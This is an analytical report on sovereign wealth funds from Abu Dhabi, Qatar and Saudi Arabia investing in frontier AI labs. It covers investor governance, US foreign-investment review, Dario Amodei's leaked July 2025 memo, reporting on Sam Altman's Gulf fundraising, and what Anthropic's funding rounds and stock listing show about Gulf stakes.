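# Gulf State Investment in Frontier AI Labs: The Internal Debates and Public Arguments

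## Gulf state funds and why AI labs want their money

The governments of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought shares in frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They invest through funds and investment companies they own or direct. Their holdings include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Anthropic at first refused the region's money on national security and moral grounds but later reversed its position, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave staff his reasons in a leaked July 2025 memo. The debate since then has conflated why the labs took the money with what the investing governments get for it.

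### What the labs need the money for

A frontier lab's main cost is computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The lab uses it to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic gets most of its compute from other companies and has to reserve it years ahead. In November 2026 it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030.

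The income that has to cover these bills is much less certain. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, but about 80% of it came from businesses that pay according to use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In the same six months, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion, about four-fifths of its compute bill, on computing for research and future models that had yet to earn anything.

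Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it reserves too little computing capacity, but may not have the revenue to pay for it if it reserves too much. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

Outside investors cover the gap between AI labs' costs and their revenue. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round and xAI raised $20 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion, then another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

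The Gulf could supply less of the funding AI labs want than the debate sometimes implies. The region's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds that answer to the state's rulers or government) invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly half of it in the United States, according to Arab News' *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?* (2026). That total covers 108 deals across many industries and is still smaller than Anthropic's $65 billion round. Gulf funding appeals to labs because a handful of investors can each commit billions at once and then do it again a few months later.

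All these figures come from 2026, and they are a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders knew when they changed course in July 2025. The growth rate above implies revenue of only about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. The company already needed outside money, but the $900.9 billion figure should not be used to explain the July decision.

### The investors and who controls them

MGX has the widest holdings in frontier labs of any Gulf investor, with stakes in the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), conceived MGX in 2023 as a dedicated AI investment vehicle after ChatGPT set off a global scramble over AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, both from Abu Dhabi, founded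 it the next year.

MGX also manages other people's money. It closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, and Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the money came from regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. That makes MGX look more like an international asset manager than a treasury department, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and brother of the UAE's president.

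Much of the worry about MGX, which holds the state's best-known AI stakes, is that its chairman, Tahnoon bin Zayed, also advises the state on its security. This doesn't mean he uses one position to serve the other, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting* describes the company's purpose in mild terms, as support for a prosperous and sustainable future. But outsiders have no good way to tell a commercial decision from a security decision when the same man is involved in both.

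Mubadala manages about $385 billion. An Abu Dhabi state council appoints its board, which Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution to restructure board*. Its managing director, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is also vice-chairman of MGX and a director of G42. According to ABANA's *His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, he heads the agency that advises the UAE's president on strategic policy and serves as the president's special envoy to China. Because of these ties, Mubadala, G42 and MGX should not be counted as separate parties when they invest in the same companies.

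The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. It reports to a Supreme Council chaired by the Amir, Qatar's hereditary ruler, according to its own answers in IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a form state funds use to assess themselves against a voluntary code. The Amir also appoints the board, most recently in March 2026, when he named Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al-Thani chairman, according to The Peninsula's *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority* (2026).

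Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs the country's Public Investment Fund (PIF), according to the fund's announcement of its 2026 to 2030 strategy (PIF, 2026). PIF is linked to the frontier labs through HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company that has invested in xAI. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that PIF kept 51% of HUMAIN when the state oil company, Aramco, took the other 49% in November 2026. *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that HUMAIN also plans a large global venture capital fund, so Saudi money may reach more AI companies.

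None of these rulers has to win a national election. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties, rates all three states "Not Free". Qatar scores 25 (Freedom House, *Qatar*, 2026). Its emir holds all executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the courts. The UAE scores 18 (Freedom House, *United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Its seven hereditary rulers, led by Abu Dhabi's, hold final authority and ban political parties. In 2025, a UAE court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial that Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) condemns as unfair. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, scores 9 (Freedom House, *Saudi Arabia*, 2026), and its authorities executed at least 356 people in 2025, a record.

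Freedom House gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia 0 points out of 4, and Qatar 1, on whether the government operates with openness and transparency. No parliamentary inquiry or free press in these countries is likely to reveal why a fund bought a particular stake, so most of the evidence has to come from the American side of each deal.

### Shares, data centres and services

People who argue about "Gulf money in AI" often have different transactions in mind. A lab can sell shares to a Gulf fund, build or rent data centres in the Gulf, or sell access to its models to customers there, and it can do any one of these without the others.

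In a primary sale, a lab sells newly issued shares and can spend the money on compute anywhere. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells to the fund and the lab receives nothing. Either way, the fund gains a claim on the lab's future value, which can be worth a great deal. An MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the close on November 19, 2026, the day the shares began trading on the Nasdaq, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Varghese. This is the firm's own figure, and it will change with the share price. A stake in a famous American company may also bring some respectability. Human Rights Watch describes a long-term UAE strategy to improve its reputation abroad, partly by hosting global events. AI stakes could plausibly serve the same purpose, though this is an inference.

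A data centre in the Gulf puts chips on the host state's territory, under its laws and within reach of its police. It also brings construction, energy sales and technical jobs. HUMAIN is aiming for 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and Qatar's national AI company, Qai, has announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firm Brookfield, according to Blake. The state also gains diplomatically. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026), a column in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, argues that Washington now values the Gulf for more than oil, shipping lanes and military bases, because the region hosts part of AI's physical infrastructure. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE, Qatar and Israel signed an AI pact with the United States in November 2026.

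A lab that runs its models in Gulf data centres also has to worry about missile attacks and about what the host government might do with the hardware in a dispute. HUMAIN began hardening its sites against attack during the Iran war, according to Martin. A lab that sells shares to QIA and spends the money in Texas avoids both risks.

Selling services is the most ordinary of these transactions. A ministry, bank or oil company pays to use a model over the internet, while the model can stay on the lab's servers elsewhere. The Gulf state can use the model in its offices and industries, and potentially in its policing, so the lab's rules on permitted use matter more here than its list of shareholders. The state gains no ownership, and the lab can cut off the service. This dependence is one plausible reason for Saudi Arabia to have its own model, and HUMAIN is developing an Arabic one called ALLaM.

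A fund's investments in AI labs and its data centre projects can support each other. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) reports that MGX's stated strategy combines building AI hubs in the UAE, the United States and Europe with backing leading AI companies. A fund that wants data centres at home might well hope that a lab it has backed will fill them. Whether it can insist on that depends on the terms of its investment.

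### How an investor can influence a company

Investors usually influence a company through votes, board seats, access to information, contract terms and the prospect of future money. A purely financial investment gives the investor a share of the gains but no say over the company's technology, data centres or policies. This removes most of these sources of influence, but not the prospect of future money.

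Votes and board seats are the easiest to check, because a company has to disclose them when it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing, describes how they are divided from the listing onwards. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so a Gulf fund could own a large stake and still be unable to win a vote on those matters that the founders oppose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Another class of shares, mainly for strategic business partners, has no votes. Other labs have different arrangements.

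The information investors receive is harder to trace. Large shareholders in a private company commonly see its accounts, and some negotiate for more. Varghese reports that MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI at their October 2026 meeting. Knowing two rivals' sales is useful to an investor, but it is very different from seeing unreleased models or security plans.

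An investor can negotiate contract terms such as a right to buy into the next funding round, a veto over a sale of the company, or a promise to build a data centre in a particular place. Outsiders rarely see these agreements in full. An investor may also have other business ties to the lab. MGX, for instance, holds shares in SpaceX, whose AI division is one of the companies Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity from.

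An investor can gain soft power, meaning influence without formal rights, over a lab that expects to need more of its money. MGX's part in OpenAI's $122 billion round was its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Executives who expect to need a sixth have a reason to avoid offending MGX, whether over a policy paper on authoritarian governments or the location of a data centre, even if MGX never asks them for anything. This kind of influence leaves very little evidence. It should be strongest when a lab needs cash soon and has few other places to get it. A stock market listing should therefore weaken it, since the lab can then also raise money from the public.

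### How the United States reviews foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can block a deal or attach conditions to it, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026). A 2018 reform extended its authority beyond takeovers to minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information or a part in decisions about the technology. A small stake with none of these generally falls outside its authority, which gives both sides a practical reason to keep a deal purely financial. CFIUS has no authority over data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, where the American government's influence comes mainly from its control over chip exports.

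Gulf funds have long disliked the US process for reviewing their deals, complaining that reviews take months and that the reasoning is hard to make out. In 2023, Aramco's venture capital arm had to give up a stake it had already bought in an AI chip startup backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Martin (2026) describes both the complaints and the forced exit in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*.

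The Trump administration has promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. Its February 2025 policy, which also called for closer scrutiny of Chinese money, expressly includes sovereign wealth funds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Treasury plans to provide the fast track through a Known Investor Program, which would let frequent investors submit information about themselves before filing a particular deal. The department asked for public comment in February 2026. As of December 2026 the fast track was not yet in place, though an official said in September that the Treasury expected to introduce it in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

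They may not all qualify for it either. The 2025 policy requires investors to avoid partnering with foreign adversaries of the United States, such as China. By Arab News' count, China was the second-largest destination for Gulf sovereign money in the first half of 2026, and MGX's vice-chairman is the UAE president's envoy to Beijing.

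## What leaked memos and insider accounts show

On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it at length. The message is unusually frank for a fundraising announcement and includes several of the best arguments against the decision.

### Amodei's case for taking the money

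Amodei began with the amount of capital in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more", as quoted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). This is a cautious estimate of the region's wealth, since Mubadala alone manages almost four times as much, but it is far more than Anthropic could have raised that summer. According to The American Bazaar, the company had raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, so $100 billion was more than the whole company was worth. The figure does support the more modest claim that Gulf funds could cover Anthropic's next few rounds if they chose to.

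Amodei wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He did not say it would be impossible. He also assumed that Anthropic should be at the frontier, and the published extracts contain no argument that would persuade an employee who doubted it.

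Much of the pressure came from rivals. Kurko (2025) notes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump's tour of the Middle East in May 2025, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data centre project that January, backed by a UAE state investor. Amodei summed up the typical attitude at other labs as "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". (GW stands for gigawatts, a measure of the electricity a data centre draws.) He called this a race to the bottom and wrote that Anthropic, having failed to prevent it collectively, was now stuck with it as an individual company.

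This is a familiar collective action argument. Every lab might prefer that nobody took the money, but once the others do, a lab that abstains puts itself at a disadvantage and changes very little. The argument depends on abstaining having so little effect, which is debatable here because critics can hold up a prominent lab that refuses Gulf money as an example to the rest. In Amodei's favour, he wanted only to sell shares, while his rivals were planning to put data centres in the Gulf. He described selling shares as a way to recover some of the lost ground while "remaining less objectionable".

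Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". He answered that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. That's true, since any large company is likely to have some unpleasant customers and investors, but hardly anyone would defend so sweeping a rule. A narrower rule against selling large stakes to authoritarian governments is much easier to follow, and Anthropic followed something close to it when it barred Saudi buyers in 2024. Amodei's main argument against the narrower rule is that the company needed the money.

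A better reply would have been that the rulers were already very rich. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic is a lot of money, but a state that controls funds worth several hundred billion could already afford all the police and prisons it wanted. The extra wealth may therefore do less harm than the word "enrich" suggests.

The message is most convincing when it distinguishes accepting a government's money from handing it part of the AI supply chain, the chips and data centres that produce and run the models. Amodei expected AI to be the most powerful technology in the world and feared that these governments could use it to gain "military dominance" or leverage over democracies. A government that helps pay for a data centre in Texas cannot seize it as it could one on its own soil. According to The American Bazaar, Amodei therefore ruled out building data centres in the region.

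Amodei was less careful about selling Claude in the Gulf. He wrote that serving the region commercially was "pure positive" because it could improve health and help economies develop. It could, but a security ministry with an account could also use Claude for surveillance or military planning. Amodei relied on Anthropic to enforce its use policies, so the benefit depends on how well the company can detect government customers that break them and whether it would then cut them off.

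### Soft power and the plan to "hold firm"

Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries", but he acknowledged that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power", making it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future", apparently meaning the concessions he intended to refuse. He also worried that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some of those concessions. He planned to see how much the company could raise without agreeing to them, and then to "hold firm if they ask".

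Part of this is sensible. By asking first on its own terms, Anthropic would find out how much money it could raise without conditions, which might well be a lot. A fund that mainly wants returns has little reason to abandon a fast-growing company because it can't have a data centre as well. A determined executive can also refuse an explicit demand.

Investors' soft power mostly works before they ask for anything. If a colleague who knows about a coming funding round suggests cutting a paragraph on chip exports from a policy paper, a promise to refuse investors' demands doesn't help, because the investors haven't made any.

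The plan is also in tension with the first half of the message. The more Anthropic needed Gulf money to stay at the frontier, the harder it would be to hold firm. If it could easily raise the money elsewhere, holding firm would be easy, but the case for approaching dictators would be weaker. The money could also be useful but replaceable, and Anthropic's enormous rounds in 2026 suggest that this was roughly how things turned out, though Amodei couldn't have known that in July 2025.

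Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly, for instance by capping the Gulf share of each round in advance or by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any commercial deal with an investor's home government. The published extracts contain no such rules, though they may exist elsewhere. Judging by the message, the safeguard is the resolve of the same executives who had just decided that the drawbacks of an earlier refusal were too great to keep it up. The leak may have helped a little by making Amodei's promise public, since breaking it would now have some consequences for him.

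### OpenAI's pursuit of Gulf money

The most detailed insider account of OpenAI's dealings with the Gulf is in an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. They spent about 18 months on it and interviewed more than 100 people. The investigation is mainly about whether Altman can be trusted, but it also covers Gulf fundraising.

In October 2018, Saudi Arabia named Altman to an advisory board for Neom, its planned desert megacity, as news emerged of the apparent murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Altman suspended his role almost immediately, according to The Intercept (2018). By 2023 he was talking to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Mubadala and the Japanese investor SoftBank about a new chip company to compete with Nvidia and a separate AI device. OpenAI's board fired him that November, but he was back in charge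 within days. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023) reported that he was seeking tens of billions of dollars and that the talks were at an early stage when he was fired.

Plans for the chip venture, which the New Yorker calls ChipCo, then grew. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman imagined a joint entity with $5 trillion to $7 trillion of investment. The lower figure is about 13 times everything Mubadala manages. Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race* lists the sovereign funds he was courting. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired two of them, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ.

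Many OpenAI employees learned of the ChipCo plan from the newspaper. Jan Leike, who was leading OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, recalled that "Everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'", according to a New Yorker passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike then sent him a message urging him not to suggest, falsely, that they had approved the effort. Both men could technically be right, since Altman could have told the safety teams about ChipCo without asking for their approval. Even so, OpenAI handled this worse than Anthropic, whose chief executive at least gave staff his reasons himself.

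Outsiders' worries about ChipCo centered on American security and had little to do with who owned OpenAI. *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that an alternative chip and computing industry in an authoritarian region friendly with China and Russia could endanger that security. It cited G42's ties to China, although G42 had reduced some of its investments there. It was more concerned that Chinese users might use powerful computers in the Gulf that they could not get at home. An analyst told GZERO Media that Altman's partnerships with foreign governments could conflict with American strategy. Washington had already intervened in the chip industry in 2018, when it blocked the sale of Qualcomm to Broadcom, then based in Singapore.

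These objections concern factories and computers in the Gulf, which are beyond the line that Amodei later drew. OpenAI has crossed that line. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the company is building a data centre in the UAE that will cover seven times the area of Central Park and use about as much electricity as Miami. Farrow added that critics in the industry and the national security establishment fear a dictator could end up with a disproportionate share of the most powerful technology on Earth.

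Farrow said that raising money in the Middle East is standard practice in Silicon Valley, but that Altman sought unusually large sums and promised unusually large infrastructure in exchange. The phrase "in exchange" describes the kind of trade Amodei said he would refuse. However, Farrow didn't cite contract terms, and OpenAI may have wanted a large data centre with cheap energy anyway.

A former OpenAI executive who had worked closely with Altman was harsher. According to Ynetnews' *‘Pathological liar’: New Yorker probe details allegations against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the executive likened the Middle East data centres to dangerous "portals" and called them the most reckless thing the company had done. The article also reports that American security officials worried about technology leaking to China, and that Altman has called Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX, a "dear personal friend". Such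 a friendship is one way soft power could reach a lab, but it doesn't by itself show that Altman gave anything up for it.

The investigation also covers Altman's personal ties. Speak reports in *The New Yorker’s 8 Key Allegations Against Sam Altman at OpenAI* that he explored getting a security clearance during the Biden administration, then withdrew after concerns arose about his efforts to raise "hundreds of billions" from foreign sources and about a luxury car he reportedly received from the UAE. In a podcast interview in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz mentioned more than one car and sounded slightly unsure which country's royals had given them. Speak reports no reply from Altman on this episode. The episode shows that somebody saw a risk of foreign influence, but not that the UAE got anything in return for any gift.

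OpenAI responded that much of the investigation relied on "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes" from people with agendas. Altman, who gave the reporters more than a dozen interviews, disputed several specific claims. He says he has changed positions over the years because he had to adapt to fast-moving technology, according to Ynetnews.

In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow suggested that the government conduct stronger national security reviews of Middle Eastern infrastructure plans like Altman's. It would need new powers to do so, since CFIUS can't review data centres abroad.

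### Whether staff can stop a deal

OpenAI employees seem to have stopped at least one fundraising idea by talking about leaving. Former employees say that in the company's early years Greg Brockman, now its president, proposed raising money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. This "countries plan" had nothing to do with the Gulf. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, believed that Altman gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers.

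OpenAI calls this characterisation "ridiculous" and says people merely discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Brockman denies that he meant to auction the technology and remembers a more collaborative proposal. Marantz says nearly everyone involved agrees that some version of the plan existed, so the dispute is over what it was and how seriously executives took it. If the former employees are right, a lab's researchers can block a source of money when the lab needs them to stay.

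That kind of leverage may not have lasted. Leike objected to how Altman presented ChipCo, but the published accounts don't mention anyone threatening to resign over it. A few months earlier, most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign to get Altman back.

It is still unclear how Anthropic's staff reacted to the July 2025 message. The American Bazaar, The Decoder, Kurko and Oladimeji all quote Amodei, but none quotes an employee's reply or describes a discussion afterwards. That doesn't mean staff agreed, since they may have argued at length in Slack threads that never reached a reporter. The person who leaked the message may have been angry about the decision, but could equally have just thought it was news. Amodei wrote "we believe it’s the right one overall", which sounds as if he was explaining a choice that he and his colleagues had already made.

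### How far to trust leaks and insiders

In the July message, the chief executive was making his own case to people whose support he needed to keep. He had good reason to emphasize motives they would respect, such as staying at the frontier, and less reason to mention others, such as a higher valuation or pressure from existing shareholders. Nothing in the extracts suggests that those other motives mattered, but a chief executive would tend to leave them out. The extracts also don't show what the board or the other co-founders said, or whether any of them disagreed.

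Amodei's admissions about dictators and soft power are decent evidence that he saw the risks, but weaker evidence of how much they troubled him. They make the message more believable, because he could have left them out if he only wanted to persuade staff to accept the decision. But staff at a company that had turned down Saudi money were going to raise these points anyway, so raising them first was also good tactics.

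Private messages can also be hasty. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei apologised in March 2026 for another leaked memo, in which he had called OpenAI's employees "gullible". By then he had good reason to expect that anything he wrote to staff might reach the press, so future leaks from Anthropic will probably be less revealing than this one.

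A different problem with the accounts of OpenAI is that some of the insiders now compete with it. The investigation draws on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and by Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that both men later left to found their own AI companies. Jack Clark, who described the countries plan as a "prisoner's dilemma" designed to make nations pay, is head of policy at Anthropic. Marantz pointed out that Anthropic was by then raising money in the Middle East too.

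Farrow and Marantz knew about this problem. Marantz says they pressed especially hard on claims that would help a competitor, and Farrow spent months investigating lurid rumours that rivals were spreading about Altman's private life and found no corroboration. They also had documents from the time to support their account of the countries plan, and a named witness to the ChipCo dispute, Leike. There is less public evidence for the claim that Altman traded infrastructure for Gulf money. Testing it would require seeing the terms of the deals.

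## What the deals and company filings show

Gulf funds buy into AI labs under contracts that stay private, but one of the earliest purchases went through a bankruptcy court in Delaware and left a public record.

### The FTX sale and the Saudi exclusion

The crypto exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and still held the shares when it collapsed. In March 2024 its bankruptcy estate was selling them to repay customers. Unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, and one said executives had cited national security. According to The Block's summary of the report, Anthropic was still considering other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala.

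FTX then agreed to sell about two-thirds of its stake for $884 million. BTW Media reports that ATIC Third International Investment, a company aligned with Mubadala, was the largest buyer, taking nearly $500 million of the shares. (BTW Media gives the sum in pounds, apparently by mistake.) The trading firm Jane Street, funds managed by Fidelity, the venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation bought most or all of the rest. ATIC's shares came to roughly 3% of Anthropic at the time.

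This was a secondary sale, so the money went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic. The sale shows that Anthropic accepted an Abu Dhabi state investor as a sizeable shareholder 16 months before Amodei's memo, but not that it was willing to rely on Gulf funding in 2024. A company usually can't choose who buys shares from an existing holder unless its agreements let it object. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic had either such a right or enough influence over the bankers to keep Saudi buyers out, and it could presumably have kept Mubadala out too.

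The only exclusion on record from 2024 is of Saudi Arabia, so the usual story, that Anthropic refused the region's money and later changed its mind, is too simple. The company may well have had a broader rule against selling new shares to Gulf governments, and the July 2025 memo reads as though it did.

The national security explanation is also weakly supported, because it comes from one anonymous source, with no detail about the threat. Washington was worried at the time about links between Abu Dhabi's G42 and China, so a general concern about technology leaking through the Gulf would have counted against Mubadala as well. Anthropic's executives may have thought Saudi Arabia was a worse partner for other reasons, such as the Khashoggi murder, but that is a guess.

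Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property group DAMAC, also bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. He paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares after his investment chief called late one night with a couple of hours left to bid. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* calls him the first notable investor from the region to buy in, but ATIC spent ten times as much in the same sale, so he was at most the first notable private investor from the region.

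### The rounds after the memo

Anthropic sold new shares to Gulf funds within about six weeks of the memo. Each sale below was wholly or mainly primary, so this time all or most of the money went to the company.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Gulf state investors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as a co-lead, and QIA |
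| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX and QIA |
| November 2026 (stock market listing) | $119.5 billion | Just under $1.8 trillion at the first day's close | MGX |

Anthropic named QIA among the investors in its September 2025 and February 2026 announcements. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports QIA's part in the May round, and Varghese reports MGX's part in the February and May rounds. None of these sources gives the amount either fund invested. This is a serious gap, because the case for taking the money rested on its size. Other investors could probably have replaced the two funds if they supplied a tenth of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in these three rounds, but replacing them would have been much harder if they supplied a third.

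The September round is the best test of Amodei's argument because it came so soon after he made it. QIA was one of many investors, and an American firm, ICONIQ, led the round. Without Qatar, Anthropic might have raised a little less or accepted a lower price, but nothing about the round suggests it would have failed. Amodei was also thinking about later, larger rounds, and MGX took a leading part in the next one.

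Varghese says MGX already held some Anthropic shares when it co-led the February round, but doesn't explain how MGX got them. MGX may have bought them from employees or earlier investors, or Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, may have transferred the shares that ATIC bought from FTX. Funding announcements alone therefore don't show everyone who owns a lab.

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had ample cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. On those figures, most of the Gulf funds' money was probably still unspent. The money was still useful, because Anthropic has promised to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing in the coming years, and suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with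 a customer that has large reserves. But it is hard to argue that Anthropic would have had to stop training models in 2026 without the money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar.

No Saudi fund is among the reported investors in any of these rounds, but Saudi money could have arrived indirectly. Dina reported that regional sovereign funds are among the backers of MGX's first fund. If MGX bought any of its Anthropic shares through that fund, the fund's backers share in the profit without appearing on Anthropic's list of investors.

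### The listing and MGX's $20 billion

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. Seven companies that make chips or sell computing, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. None of the seven is from the Gulf. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, and existing holders received about $2 billion, according to figures the company published the day after trading began (Anthropic, 2026).

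The company raised more money at once than the $100 billion Amodei had looked to the Middle East for, and most of it came from the public and the company's own suppliers. He now has much less reason to worry about what a Gulf fund will do in the next round.

The listing also left no practical way to exclude Saudi Arabia, because its Public Investment Fund can buy the public shares like anyone else with a brokerage account. Large investors in American stocks have to report their holdings each quarter, so a Saudi purchase made before the end of December should appear in a filing in February 2027.

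MGX bought more shares in the public offering, according to a Bloomberg report that Varghese cites. The $20 billion gain that its spokesperson reported is for the whole stake, at the first day's closing price of $97.17. A gain that large would make MGX one of Anthropic's biggest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) in *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The share price fell to $88.91 on the second day (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Since the stake must have been worth more than $20 billion to show such a gain, the fall reduced its value by at least $1.7 billion.

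MGX has not made clear whether the $20 billion includes the shares that ATIC bought from FTX, which could be worth a large fraction of that amount. Gulf News cites a Forbes estimate that DAMAC's stake is worth $1.9 billion and that nearly three-quarters of it came from FTX. By that estimate, the shares Sajwani bought from FTX for $50 million are worth about $1.4 billion. ATIC spent about ten times as much, so if it paid the same price per share and never sold, its shares would be worth around $14 billion.

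If MGX's figure includes those shares, about two-thirds of the gain comes from a purchase that gave Anthropic no money. If it doesn't, Abu Dhabi's state investors may together have gained more than $30 billion.

MGX could have made $20 billion without the FTX shares. A dollar invested in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, was worth about four dollars at the close of the first day of trading, after adjusting for the shares Anthropic had issued since. MGX would have had to invest nearly $7 billion in February, almost a quarter of the round, to gain $20 billion from that purchase alone. It would have needed less if it had also bought shares earlier at lower prices. The spokesperson credited the gain to investing across several rounds at an attractive average valuation, which fits either explanation.

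Amodei remarked that the investment would enrich "dictators". The FTX shares have probably enriched Abu Dhabi about as much as any shares Anthropic sold it directly, and Anthropic let the FTX sale go through while it was supposedly keeping its distance from the region.

### What a Gulf shareholder can vote on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock created for the listing, only two of which bring a share of the profits. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, have one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Classes F and T consist of one share each and determine who controls the company.

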